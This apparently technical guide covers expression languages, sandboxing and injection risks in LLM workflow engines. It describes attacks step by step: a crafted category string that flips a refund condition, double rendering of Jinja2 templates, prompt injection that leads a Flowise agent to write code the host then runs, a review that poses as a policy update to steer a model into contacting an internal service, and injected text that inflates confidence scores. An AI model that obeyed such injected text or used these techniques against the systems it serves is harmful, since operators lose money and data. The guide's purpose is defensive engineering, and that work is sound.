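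## What do small expression languages and process isolation change?

n8n now has two quite different defences: an isolate for expressions in general and, as an option, a fixed set of operations for simple ones. Other engines have relied on one of these ideas from the start. Some use a small language that has no way to name a file, a module or a class. Others keep a full programming language and run it in a place with no credentials and no network.

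### A language without files or classes

Common Expression Language (CEL) is an open-source language from Google for writing short conditions inside larger programs. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across groups of machines, uses CEL. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) gives the rule `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, which stops someone from accidentally starting hundreds of copies of a program. According to CEL's *Language Definition*, an expression only computes an output from its inputs and always finishes.

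CEL's values are numbers, booleans, text, raw bytes, null, lists, maps (its dictionaries), messages (records with declared fields) and types. In Python, `().__class__` is a class whose attributes lead to every other class in the program. CEL's nearest equivalent is the `type` function, which returns `int` for `1`, `type` for `int`, and `type` for `type`. A dot can read an entry of a map or a field of a message, but it causes an error after any other value. The expression `"".__class__` is therefore grammatical in CEL but fails when evaluated, even though nobody has put `__class__` on a list of forbidden names.

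CEL also rules out the giant numbers that can exhaust a Python process. It has no operator for powers, its integers have 64 bits, and a result that doesn't fit causes an error.

Instead of loops, CEL has a few macros that go through an existing list or map. For example, `order.items.exists(i, i.price > 100)` is true if any item costs more than 100. Google's *Common Expression Language* describes the language as non-Turing complete, which means it cannot express some computations.

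The host application decides which variables exist and can declare a type for each, so a checker can find mistakes before the expression runs. If the shop declares `confidence` as a floating-point number, the checker rejects the misspelling `confidense`, which Python would report only when the first refund ticket arrived. It also rejects `confidence >= 1`, because `1` is an integer, unless the host allows comparisons between different number types.

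In CEL, `&&` (its `and`) returns false if either side is false, even if the other side raises an error, and the order doesn't matter. If a model step forgets to return a confidence, the Python condition `confidence >= 0.9 and category == "refund"` raises an error for every ticket. The same condition in CEL returns false for billing tickets and raises an error only for refunds, so a developer who tests it with billing tickets will miss the problem. However, CEL doesn't treat non-empty text as true, so a condition that combines `approved` with another test raises an error if `approved` holds the text "false".

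### Limits on cost

An expression that always ends can still take far too long. CEL's definition gives an example of nested macros in which each level loops over a two-element list, doubling the work. The innermost expression divides by zero, but the evaluator continues to the next element because an error doesn't settle whether a test holds for all elements. With thirty levels, it would attempt the division about a billion times. The definition leaves it to each implementation to let applications limit the nesting or disable the macros.

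Kubernetes counts units of work while it evaluates an expression, and stops when the count passes a limit. A comparison adds 1 unit, and writing out a list adds at least 40. Searching text for a pattern adds the length of the pattern times the length of the text. The count depends only on the expression and its data, so it is the same on a slow machine as on a fast one. Kubernetes' *package cel* sets the limit at 1,000,000 units for one expression, or about 0.1 seconds, and at 10,000,000 for a set of validation rules, or about a second. The refund condition would use only a few units.

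For some resources, Kubernetes also estimates an expression's worst case when someone saves it, and rejects the expression if it could take too much computation. The estimate depends on how long each text or list might be, so Google (2023) recommends declaring a maximum for all of them. An engine that copied this design would need a maximum length for `summary`, which is a sensible limit for a model's output anyway. The estimator can also be wrong. Red Hat records a bug in which it ignored the declared maximum for one type of field and so rejected harmless rules, though this is safer than accepting rules that take too much computation.

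### CEL in Agno

Agno accepts CEL strings in place of Python functions, so that it can store them in a database and users can edit them in its visual editor. The refund check could look like this:

```python
Condition(
    name="Refund check",
    evaluator='session_state.category == "refund" && session_state.confidence >= 0.9',
    steps=[refund],
    else_steps=[human_review],
)
```

The expression must return true or false. It can read five variables: the workflow's input, the text of the previous step, the outputs of earlier steps, extra data from the caller, and the session state. The session state is a map without declared fields, so a checker can't verify that a field such as `confidence` exists, and a misspelled name causes an error only at run time.

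In a loop, the engine repeats the steps and a CEL expression only determines when to stop. Agno's example runs a researcher and a reviewer at most five times, with the end condition `all_success && current_iteration >= 2`. Agno counts from one and checks the condition after each round, so the loop runs at least twice. A loop condition gets a different set of variables that doesn't include the session state.

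Agno's routers use CEL to return the name of the next step. One example reads the name from the session state, which would let any step that writes there choose the route. The damage is limited because the name must match one of the steps the author listed.

### Power Fx and Bedrock's conditions

Power Fx, Microsoft's formula language modelled on Excel, is much larger than CEL. Microsoft describes it as a general-purpose language and says that most functions only compute a value, but some change data, and that connectors reach hundreds of data sources and web services.

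In Microsoft's declarative workflows, a value that begins with `=` is a Power Fx formula. Microsoft's *Declarative Workflows* describes separate actions for calling tools, so a condition doesn't need to call one, and the C# version lets the author require a person's approval before a tool runs. The host can cap the length of a formula and the depth of its calls, which Microsoft's sample configuration sets at 10,000 characters and 50 levels. In a bank workflow from notanaha (2025), *Orchestrating Multi-Agent Conversations with Microsoft Foundry Workflows*, a typical condition converts an agent's reply to capitals and searches it for "[ADDRESS CHANGE]". If the phrase is there, the workflow passes the customer to another agent.

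Amazon Bedrock Flows, the workflow builder in Amazon's cloud service AWS, has the smallest language of the three. AWS's *Node types for your flow* lists six comparisons and the words `and`, `or` and `not`, but no arithmetic or functions. The workflow's author gives each input to a condition a name, a type and a location where Bedrock can find its value. In AWS's *Create a flow with a condition node*, for instance, the input `retailPrice` is a number from `$.data.retailPrice`. Bedrock checks these types when the flow runs, so a confidence of "high" would fail before the comparison.

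AWS's *FlowCondition* limits a Bedrock condition to 64 characters, and *ConditionFlowNodeConfiguration* allows five conditions per node. The refund condition has 46 characters with the parentheses that AWS recommends. Adding ` and (amount <= 50)` to cap the shop's automatic refunds at 50 euros would bring it to 65, so the author would have to leave out some parentheses or shorten a name.

| Language | Refund condition | What an expression can reach |
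|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | `category == "refund" and confidence >= 0.9` | the attributes of every value, and through them the classes that the program has loaded |
| CEL, in Agno | `session_state.category == "refund" && session_state.confidence >= 0.9` | the variables for that type of step, and CEL's functions |
| Power Fx | `=And(Local.category = "refund", Local.confidence >= 0.9)` | the workflow's variables, Power Fx's functions, and anything the host adds |
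| Bedrock | `(category == "refund") and (confidence >= 0.9)` | the inputs of that node |

The conditions are almost identical, but the languages differ in what other expressions they allow. By this measure, the short tree-walking evaluator for the refund condition also implements a small language, because its expressions use Python's syntax but can reach only the entries of the state. CEL improves on such an evaluator by providing a written definition, a type checker and rules about how much computation an expression takes, which a developer would otherwise have to work out alone.

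### What a small language leaves open

A host application can make a safe expression language dangerous by giving it access to sensitive data. In May 2026 a contributor to Microsoft's Agent Framework wanted a sample workflow to read its settings from environment variables, and made them available to the workflow's Power Fx formulas as `Env`. Environment variables often hold passwords and keys, and the first version exposed all of them to any workflow file the host loaded. The discussion in *Add Python parity sample for invoking Foundry Toolbox tools from declarative workflows* (peibekwe, 2026) shows that the contributor added a `safe_mode` setting the same day, which withholds the variables by default. An automated review then found that workflows running in the same task shared this setting, so creating one workflow could silently change what another could read. Neither problem involved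 Power Fx's own grammar or functions, and both came up in review before the change entered the framework.

CEL's definition requires any function a host adds to have no observable side effects. This matters because CEL doesn't guarantee the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression. Suppose the shop added a function `pay`, and an author wrote `category == "refund" && pay(order)`. For a billing ticket, the left side is false, but an implementation may still evaluate the right side, and the shop would pay. Kubernetes adds a function that looks up whether a user has a given permission, which fits the rule because it changes nothing.

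Expression authors also keep asking for more features. Kubernetes added CEL functions for quantities, network addresses, named text formats and version numbers in releases 1.29 to 1.34. These functions only compute values, so they add little to what an expression can access or change. Power Fx has gone further. CODE Magazine describes several levels at which a product can adopt it, from simple calculations to external data and functions with side effects. Hosts can also register their own functions, as Microsoft shows with a `Help` command. Power Fx is about as safe as CEL at the first level, but an engine should treat formulas at the last level as ordinary programs.

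The parser and evaluator can themselves have bugs. For example, a parser that calls itself for every pair of brackets can run out of memory on a deeply nested expression. CEL requires implementations to support only 12 levels of nested function calls, so an engine can refuse anything much deeper. Bedrock's 64-character limit leaves little room for such an attack.

The rest of the workflow file may offer an easier way to run code than the condition does, as with Conductor's script steps. sherma's *Declarative Agents* describes a library that uses CEL for the branches of LangGraph workflows, but its YAML files can also load Python functions by name. A small language also doesn't check whether a value such as `confidence` is accurate before using it in a condition.

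### Running the expression somewhere else

After pysandbox failed, Stinner advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. To evaluate a condition this way, the engine sends the expression and its data to a sandboxed worker process, which sends back a value. An expression can still get from `()` to the list of classes, but only inside a worker that holds no passwords and can't connect to anything. The engine can also stop the worker, even in the middle of a single huge calculation.

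The kernel in this table is the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and the network.

| Boundary | What the worker has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | its memory | the kernel and, unless someone restricts them, the user's files and network |
| Container | its own view of files, processes and network | the kernel |
| WebAssembly runtime | its memory, with no access to files or network by default | the runtime, and any functions that the host passes in |
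| Virtual machine | its own kernel | the physical machine and the software that divides it up |

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that browsers and servers can run. To evaluate Python in WebAssembly, the engine has to include a Python interpreter compiled to that format. WebAssembly suits small pieces of code well because the host starts by exposing no functions and adds them one at a time, as it does with CEL.

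None of these boundaries removes credentials automatically. A new process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, and n8n kept its encryption key in an environment variable, so an engine has to start the worker with an empty environment. Without such settings, a boundary can provide very little protection, as with PraisonAI's separate process.

It is therefore a good idea to test the sandbox from inside. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, wrote 51 small programs that do what hostile code might do: 19 look for information about the system and its files, 17 manipulate files and permissions, 8 contact the outside world and 7 attempt something destructive, such as filling the disk. They ran the programs in a cloud installation of Dyff, a framework that tests language models and executes the code they write. The container was mostly secure, but it exposed environment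 variables that needed a closer look. The test covered only one installation, run by people who take security seriously. A typical company would probably do worse, since an industry survey cited in the paper found that 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges.

### Costs of the boundary

Google, which develops CEL, says that it evaluates expressions in nanoseconds to microseconds and runs orders of magnitude faster than JavaScript in an equivalent sandbox. Measurements of how much time isolation adds to evaluating a single workflow condition are hard to find. In general, starting a virtual machine or a container takes much longer than starting a process, and sending a message to an already running worker is faster than starting any of them.

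For most LLM workflows, the delay from starting a worker hardly matters. The condition usually follows a model call that takes a second or more, so a customer who wants a refund wouldn't notice another tenth of a second. The delay matters more on a platform that evaluates thousands of conditions a minute. Its operators will want to keep workers running, but then they have to make sure that one customer's expression can't leave anything behind for the next customer's. Using a fresh worker for each expression avoids that problem but adds the startup delay to every evaluation.

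A separate worker can also be unavailable. Kubernetes gives this as a reason for evaluating CEL inside its main server, since an external service that checks the same rules could fail while the server is still running. The shop would have to decide what happens to a ticket when the worker doesn't respond, and the obvious choice is to send it to a member of staff.

The state also has to cross the boundary, normally as JSON, a text format for structured data. This is partly a benefit, because JSON can't carry methods or open connections. The engine therefore has to copy the fields it needs out of the helpdesk's client object, which is safer in any case. It also makes sense to send only the fields the condition uses, as Bedrock's named inputs do, rather than the whole conversation.

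Passing a value as JSON can also change it. Many programs read every JSON number as a floating-point number, which can't represent all whole numbers above about 9 quadrillion. CEL's conversion rules turn larger integers into text for this reason. Without such a rule, a condition that compares 17-digit order numbers could match the wrong order.

The engine also needs to treat the result a worker returns as untrusted. Python's own storage format, pickle, can run code when a program loads it, so a hostile worker could escape isolation if the engine accepted pickled results. For a condition, the engine can accept only the word `true` or `false`.

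### A flaw in an isolation layer

Vercel Sandbox runs code in isolated environments, and developers often use it for code written by AI agents. Users can restrict its network access to a list of approved servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record, reports that the security startup AIR found a way around this restriction in October 2026. The researchers designed a digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity, and sent it from the sandbox to an approved server. While handling the certificate, that server contacted a machine the researchers controlled and passed it data from the sandbox. Because the sandbox had communicated only with a server on the list, its filter did not detect a violation.

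AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. According to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time to develop a patch. The attack leaks data but doesn't give code control of the host machine. It also needs at least one approved server to carry the message. Code that installs packages or calls a model must be able to reach such a server. Evaluating a condition doesn't require network access, so an engine can block the network completely for that step and avoid the problem.

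### Which one a workflow needs

A small expression language is enough for a yes-or-no question about a few fields. The refund condition needs two comparisons and an `and`, and a separate worker would add delay and another thing to maintain but little protection. The engine still has to keep the host's additions few and harmless, and to limit each expression's length and computation.

Code that users write needs isolation, because nobody can predict which parts of the language it will use. A customer of a shared platform who wants to calculate shipping costs from a table of weights and countries will soon need loops and functions. If the platform keeps extending its condition language to provide them, it ends up like asteval, running most of a programming language inside the host process.

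Some products separate workflow control from code execution. Solace's *Environment Variables* lists one component for running agents and workflows and another, the Secure Tool Runtime, for executing tools in a sandboxed process with a choice of isolation modes. Bedrock keeps its small condition grammar and offers a separate node for Python, which was still in preview when AWS described it. The code runs in an environment that has no internet access and isn't shared with other customers. It can take up to five inputs, and the result of its last line becomes an output for later steps. A shop could calculate the shipping cost in this node and test the result in a condition of well under 64 characters.

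## How does text written by a model become part of a condition or template?

The defences described so far limit what an expression can do, but they don't identify who wrote it. In the refund workflow, the shop's staff wrote the condition and the model supplied only values to compare. An engine removes that separation if it pastes a value into a condition before parsing the condition, treats a model's text as a template, or asks a model to write the expression.

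### A quotation mark in the category

Engines fill prompts by replacing placeholders with values, and a developer might decide to fill conditions the same way. Substitution means pasting a value into the text of an expression or template before the engine parses it. The refund condition would then look like this in the workflow file:

```
"{{ category }}" == "refund" and {{ confidence }} >= 0.9
```

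For the customer with the broken kettle, the engine produces `"refund" == "refund" and 0.94 >= 0.9`, which is true. The first placeholder needs quotation marks around it because without them the text would begin `refund == "refund"`, and Python would look for a variable named `refund`.

Now suppose a customer with no right to a refund ends a message by asking for a strangely worded category, and the model complies. It returns a confidence of 0.31 and this category:

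```
billing" != "refund" or "
```

The engine's type check accepts the value, because it is text. After substitution, the condition reads:

```
"billing" != "refund" or "" == "refund" and 0.31 >= 0.9
```

The quotation mark after `billing` closes the string that the author opened, so the rest of the value becomes code. Python groups `and` before `or`, so the condition is true if "billing" differs from "refund" or if the other two comparisons both hold. Because "billing" always differs from "refund", the shop pays regardless of the confidence.

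A restricted eval can't prevent this, since the altered condition contains no names to look up. An allow-list of node types usually can't either, because the condition uses only comparisons, constants, `and` and `or`, which most workflow authors need. Rewriting the condition in CEL or moving it to an isolated worker doesn't change its result. These measures still stop the customer from running commands on the server, but they don't prevent the loss of the money.

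If the expression language is less restricted, the same quotation mark can lead to remote code execution. That happened in Semantic Kernel, where a city name could end a string early inside a filter.

### Binding the same value

With binding, the engine parses the author's text first and supplies the values afterwards, as variables:

```python
condition = compile('category == "refund" and confidence >= 0.9',
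                    "refund rule", "eval")
values = {"category": 'billing" != "refund" or "', "confidence": 0.31}
eval(condition, {"__builtins__": {}, **values})    # False
```

Python has already built the syntax tree when it reads the strange category, so the value can't add a node to it. Python compares the value, a string of 25 characters, with "refund", and the two differ.

The next table gives both results for three categories. The confidence is 0.31 each time, so the shop should never pay.

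| Category from the model | With substitution | With binding |
|---|---|---|
| `refund` | false | false |
| `refund ("cracked lid")` | syntax error | false |
| `billing" != "refund" or "` | true | false |

The case in the middle row can occur without an attacker. A model that tends to add explanations will eventually put a quotation mark in a field, and an engine that uses substitution will then fail on a legitimate ticket.

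Database programmers know this problem as SQL injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes it as user input that an application includes in a database query without proper validation, so the database can read the input as part of the command. The usual remedy is a prepared statement, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE category = ?`. The database parses the statement with the question mark in place and receives the value separately, as Python does above.

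Binding has the same limit as prepared statements, where a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name or an operator. If a workflow author wants the field a condition tests to depend on the state, the engine has to look the field up in a list of permitted fields, because pasting its name into the condition would bring back the injection risk.

Some engines, such as ffai, write values into the condition as quoted literals before parsing it. This is safe only if the code escapes every character that could end the literal, following exactly the rules of the parser that will read it. Binding the values to variables instead makes this escaping unnecessary. Python's `repr` escapes Python strings correctly, but its output isn't reliable in CEL or JavaScript, which have different rules.

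Command shells have the same weakness. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe CVE-2025-5277, a vulnerability that the security firm Snyk documented in a server that lets coding assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud. An attacker hides an instruction in a repository file, telling the assistant to add a second command to every call. When a developer who has that file open asks for a list of storage buckets, the model prepares a call containing both commands, and the server passes them to a shell, which runs both. A program can avoid this by starting the command directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell parses the text.

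A model can write characters that its input never contained, so searching incoming tickets for quotation marks is not a reliable substitute. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a demonstration against the chat interface of the AI company DeepSeek. An attacker sent a script encoded in Base64, a format that represents any data with ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked the model to decode it and return only the result. The chat page inserted the answer into its own HTML, and the browser ran the script. A filter looking for HTML tags in the attacker's message would have found none.

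### What double braces reveal about an engine

A workflow file doesn't show whether an engine substitutes or binds values. The documentation for Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for coordinating agents, contains conditions in two styles. An example in Solace's *Workflows* sends urgent tickets to a different agent with the condition `{{classify_ticket.output.priority}} == 'critical'`, which has no quotation marks around the placeholder. Plain substitution would turn this into `critical == 'critical'` and cause an error over an unknown name, so the engine must either bind the value or add the quotation marks itself.

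Solace's *Workflow Development* puts quotation marks around the placeholder by hand, as in `'{{classify.output.category}}' == 'simple'`. An author would write the condition this way for an engine that uses plain substitution. With binding, the quotation marks would turn the placeholder into ordinary text unless the engine handled them specially. The same guide also puts quotation marks around a credit score before comparing it with 700. After plain substitution, that condition would compare text with a number, which causes an error in Python.

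Solace calls its conditions "a safe expression syntax" and lists the comparisons, boolean operators and literals that an author can use. The altered refund condition uses only what that list permits. Another version of Solace's *Workflows* includes part of the code for loops, which passes the workflow's state and the condition, with its placeholders still in it, to a function named `evaluate_condition`. The call doesn't show whether that function binds the values or pastes them into the condition.

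None of this is evidence of a flaw in Solace, but a team choosing an engine has to read or test the function that evaluates conditions. A simple test is to put a single quotation mark in a field and run a condition that compares the field with "refund". An engine that binds or escapes the value correctly returns false, whereas plain substitution causes a syntax error. Solace's *Creating Workflows with the CLI (Early Access)* currently advises against using the feature in production and warns that its behaviour may change, so the test would be worth repeating after an upgrade.

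Two other engines use double braces and do explain what happens to the values:

- Keep, a platform for handling alerts, puts quotation marks around them. A processor load of 70 becomes `'70'`, so its documentation compares it with `'70'` as well.
- Sim binds most environment values as strings but treats numbers, booleans and null as literals, so the condition `{{MAX_RETRIES}} === 3` compares two numbers.

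Whichever method an engine uses, the workflow author can reduce the risk by limiting what the model may return. In Solace's *Creating Workflows*, a classifier's output schema allows only "billing", "technical" or "general" as the request type. If the engine enforces this list, a category containing a quotation mark never reaches the condition. The author can't restrict `summary` this way because it has to stay free text.

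### Values in templates and values used as templates

Jinja2 parses a template much as Python parses an expression, and whatever stands between double braces is code. The state can supply a value for such a template, or it can end up supplying part of the template itself. In this example, a model has written a small sum between braces:

```python
text = "{{ 7 * 7 }}"

env.from_string("Summary: {{ summary }}").render(summary=text)
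# Summary: {{ 7 * 7 }}

env.from_string("Summary: " + text).render()
# Summary: 49
```

In the first call, Jinja2 parses the author's template and then inserts the model's text, including its braces. In the second, the developer adds the model's text to the template before Jinja2 parses it, so Jinja2 calculates the sum in that text. Without a sandbox, an expression in the model's text could then do far more than arithmetic, using the same techniques that escape a restricted eval.

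Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a documented case from an earlier study of LLM agents. The application passed the model's entire reply to Jinja2 as a template. The attacker told the model to ignore its instructions and render a template expression. The model included the expression in its reply, and Jinja2 evaluated it, which ran a command on the server. The application could have avoided this by passing the reply as a value, as in the first call above.

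A workflow can make the same mistake in two steps that each look harmless. Suppose the shop's engine fills `Your problem: {{ summary }}` and stores the result as `letter`. A later step appends `Regards, {{ staff_name }}` and renders the whole text. The first rendering treats `summary` only as a value, so any braces in it are copied into `letter` unchanged. The second rendering then treats those braces as code. n8n's web forms had this flaw (CVE-2026-27493).

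The shop can fix this by changing the second template to `{{ letter }} Regards, {{ staff_name }}`, so that the letter is a value again. Solace avoids double rendering in step inputs by looking up each placeholder and returning the stored value without searching it for more placeholders.

Double rendering is hard to spot in review because each step is correct by itself, and the two may be far apart in the file or belong to different people. It can also stay hidden for months, since few customers write double braces. The first sign could be a ticket from a web developer who pastes in template code.

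### Haystack, Jinja2 and LangChain

Some applications deliberately let their users write templates. Haystack, deepset's framework for building LLM applications, joins components into pipelines, and several of these components take a Jinja2 template. NVD's *CVE-2024-41950 Detail* (2024) explains that if an application let its users create and run pipelines from scratch, anyone who could write such a template could run any code on the machine.

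deepset's *Haystack 2.3.1* lists six affected components. Four of them build prompts. The fifth, `OutputAdapter`, converts one component's output into the form that another needs, and the sixth, `ConditionalRouter`, uses Jinja2 expressions to choose a branch. The `PipelineTemplate` class had the same problem. OSV's *GHSA-hx9v-6r9f-w677* (2024) rates the flaw 7.5 and gives two workarounds: keep users away from these components, or let them pick only from templates that someone has selected in advance.

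To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control the template. Text that only filled a placeholder, whether it came from a customer or a model, could not trigger it. But if an application has a model assemble the pipeline, the model writes the template, and a prompt injection could put an outsider's text into it.

Version 2.3.1 fixed the flaw by running these templates in Jinja2's sandbox, which checks attribute access and function calls at runtime and blocks, for example, access to attributes that begin with an underscore. As a result, `OutputAdapter` and `ConditionalRouter` can no longer return users' inputs.

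The sandbox itself then needed repairs, including two for format strings, which Ronacher had first dealt with in 2016. The sandbox replaces a string's `format` method with a safe version when a template calls it directly. In CVE-2024-56326, a template could store a reference to the method and pass it to a filter (a function that a template applies to a value) that called it later. None of Jinja2's own filters did this, so the attack depended on a filter that the application had added. CVE-2025-27516 did not require a custom filter, because Jinja2's built-in `attr` filter, which fetches an attribute by name, returned the original method. Jinja2 fixed the first flaw in version 3.1.5 and the second in 3.1.6.

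Version 3.1.5 also fixed CVE-2024-56201, a compiler bug that attackers could exploit with or without the sandbox. They had to control both a template's content and its file name, which few applications allow.

An application that moved to Haystack 2.3.1 in July 2024 and never updated Jinja2 would therefore still have an imperfect sandbox. That sandbox is a reasonable second layer of defense for templates from known users, but it isn't enough to justify letting strangers write templates.

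LangChain's CVE-2025-65106, from November 2025, also involves untrusted template text, and only applications that accepted such text were exposed. LangChain's prompt template formats include Python format strings and Mustache, a simple template language with double braces. A placeholder in either could read attributes of the objects that the application passed in, and so reach their internals. LangChain fixed this in versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 of its core package by restricting what a placeholder can contain. Format strings now accept only plain variable names, and Mustache placeholders can look inside dictionaries and lists but not other objects.

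That fix resembles the small expression languages. Most prompts need only a name between the braces, so LangChain could remove attribute access from these two formats without making them much less useful.

### Flowise and code that a model writes

Binding doesn't help when the model is supposed to write the code. Flowise, an open-source tool for building LLM applications by dragging nodes onto a canvas, has a node called CSV Agent that answers questions about a table, much as Langroid's table agent does. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), a question goes through five stages:

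1. Flowise runs a short Python script that reads the table and extracts the name and type of each column. The script runs in Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.
2. Flowise writes a prompt containing the column names, their types and the user's question, and tells the model to reply only with code that uses pandas or numpy.
3. The model returns Python code.
4. Flowise compares the code with a list of forbidden patterns and rejects it if one matches.
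5. Pyodide runs whatever passes.

The prompt forbids imports, `eval` and file operations, and states that Flowise will reject code containing them. A prompt injection in the question can make the model ignore these instructions, which leaves the list of patterns as the only barrier. One pattern was meant to reject imports of anything but pandas and numpy, but it checked only the first module in a Python import statement, which can name several.

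Anyone who could send a message to a chatflow with this node could attempt the attack without an account. GitLab also describes a version in which an attacker with an account configures the chatflow to use their own server in place of a model provider. The server would reply with hostile Python, so the attacker would not need to manipulate a model into producing it.

Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0, and the advisory came out on April 21, 2026. Two days later, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and reports vulnerabilities, told Flowise about another flaw in the same function. NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026) describes an almost identical path, in which a prompt injection makes the model write a malicious script, the script gets past the forbidden patterns, and Pyodide executes it without a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) lists 3.1.1 as the version tested and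 3.1.3 as the fixed version.

Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attack needs no authentication. It attributes the flaw to a failure to sufficiently clean the untrusted data that goes into the prompt. Better cleaning seems to be the wrong fix, because no known method reliably prevents prompt injection and the user's question has to reach the model somehow. The column names also go into the prompt, so a stranger's table might contain an instruction in one of its headings even if every user is honest. Flowise can control what the resulting code can access, but a better list of patterns does little to help with that.

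Pyodide did not provide that control. WebAssembly normally gives code no access to files or the network, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-69264* (2026) explains that Pyodide by default gives Python code a bridge to JavaScript's global object. Under Node.js, that object offers `eval` and a way to load modules for accessing files and running system commands.

In CVE-2026-69264, a case of substitution, Flowise pasted the encoded contents of the CSV file into the text of its own Python script for extracting column names. A crafted value could end the string early, and Python would parse the rest as code. Flowise had two functions for checking Python but applied neither to this script, presumably because Flowise had written the script itself. Passing the contents to Pyodide as a variable would have prevented Python from parsing them as code.

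| Flaw in the CSV Agent | Text that Python runs | Who can attack | Severity (CVSS 3.1) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41264 | code written by the model | anyone who can send the chatflow a message | 9.8 | 3.1.0 |
| CVE-2026-70477 | code written by the model | anyone who can send the chatflow a message | 9.0 | 3.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-69264 | file contents pasted into Flowise's script | someone allowed to create or edit chatflows, after which any visitor can trigger it | 9.9 | 3.1.3 |

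An engine can often avoid running model-written code by asking for a structured request. For the average age of Dutch customers, the model could return this:

```json
{"operation": "mean", "column": "age",
 "where": {"column": "country", "equals": "NL"}}
```

The engine checks the operation against a short list of allowed operations and the columns against the table, then calls the pandas function itself. A prompt injection can still make the engine compute the wrong average, but not run a system command. With this design, users can ask only questions that someone has planned for. If that is too narrow, the generated code should run in an isolated worker that holds only the table, with any bridge to the host removed.

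Applications that have a model write database queries face the same choice. In a study by Pedro and colleagues that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarise, a chatbot built with LangChain used a model to turn questions into SQL and ran the result on a PostgreSQL database. A plain request for the whole table of users was enough to make the model write that query. Prepared statements do not help here because the model writes the statement itself, and prompt injection bypassed instructions in the prompt not to delete or change anything. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement. An account that could only read the product table would have limited the damage, whatever the model wrote.

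### Two studies of the path through the model

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, an earlier study by Tong Liu and colleagues, looked for this path systematically. Their tool, LLMSmith, used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to trace how user input could pass through a model to a function that executes code. The researchers then wrote prompts to exploit the paths. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that Liu's team found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and that 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers.

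These numbers show that the mistake was common among frameworks when the researchers looked. They are a poor guide to current versions because developers have since patched many of the flaws. A vulnerable function also harms only the applications that use it. Still, the Langroid and Flowise advisories of 2026 describe the same path, so developers have continued to build it.

An August 2026 study by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian covers eight classic web vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and template injection. They found documented cases involving a model for five of them and constructed scenarios for the other three. They excluded attacks in which a model writes program code, which earlier work had covered. They conclude that the vulnerability is usually already present in another component, such as a template renderer that evaluates whatever it receives, and that the model carries an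 attacker's influence to that component.

In one of the constructed scenarios, an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses that outsiders can't reach. The test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address it receives. The same machine runs an administrative service that accepts only local connections. In four of the five attacks, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to probe a port, read user records, or change data with or without a visible reply. In the fifth, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and the model read it when another user asked about the concert.

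The researchers tried these attacks on seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially, so an application can become safer or more dangerous when its operator switches models, even if its code stays the same. The experiment can't show how many real applications have the flaw, because the researchers deliberately left out any check on the addresses.

A hardened version of TicketOracle lists the permitted addresses in its prompt and instructs the model to refuse all others. The instruction hidden in the review was written to defeat this restriction by posing as a policy update that added the administrative service to the list. The list in the prompt is just text the model reads, so an attacker can try to amend it with more text. If the tool compared each address with a list in its own code, the review could not change the result.

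## How can injected text steer a workflow when no code escapes?

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund on a kettle they dropped. The model would normally return the category "refund" with a confidence of 0.40, and a staff member would open the ticket. But this customer ends the message by claiming that the support team has already verified the refund and that the classification is certain, and the model returns 0.95 instead. The engine binds the value and correctly evaluates `category == "refund" and confidence >= 0.9` as true, so the shop pays the refund.

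None of the defences described so far would help, because the evaluator works as it should. The message contains nothing that could become code, and both values have their declared types. Reversing the condition wouldn't help either. Sim's moderation gate, for example, blocks high toxicity scores, so an attacker would aim for a low one.

### How often a false label gets through

The refund model writes its confidence as an ordinary number, so an attacker can ask for a high one in a message. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested a measure that looks harder to influence, the probability a model assigns to its top label. They had three LLMs sort news articles into four topics, and added a note to each article saying that editors had verified a wrong topic. They used a gate to send low-confidence answers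 to a person, and set its threshold to flag about 5% of articles without the note.

The note produced the attacker's label for 23–65% of articles, depending on the model and the run, and the gate missed 36–73% of these false labels. Adding a sentence that called the label certain and asked for full probability raised these rates to 99–100% and 95–100%, respectively. An attacker can write that sentence without access to the model. Asking a second LLM didn't help, since it chose the same wrong topic in 99–100% of cases.

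The gate misses so much because models are nearly certain about most ordinary articles. To flag only 5% of those articles, it has to pass all but the least confident answers. In one set of runs, the probability cutoff was between 0.62 and 0.72, so a false label at 0.73 passed.

Some workflows use a decision model, which writes no text and only chooses among the options it receives, returning a probability for each. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven of these systems on 16 tasks, including customer support. They appended text to the evidence to try to make the system choose each wrong option in turn. Fixed templates succeeded in 6.3–33.1% of attempts on average. A search that used the returned probabilities as feedback raised this to 31.6–99.4%, and a successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries. A shop's customer doesn't see the probabilities, so the lower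 figures are closer to the risk the shop faces, unless the customer knows which model the shop uses and can practise on it.

Injected text can steer a workflow without containing an instruction. In *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a flawed argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2% of the correct decisions made by Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, while a direct command changed 92.0%. Hu and colleagues also simulated a service that acts on its own when confidence is at least 0.8. Across all their attacks, 13.8% of the attacked requests ended in a wrong automated action, and the service had to pass another 41.3% to a person.

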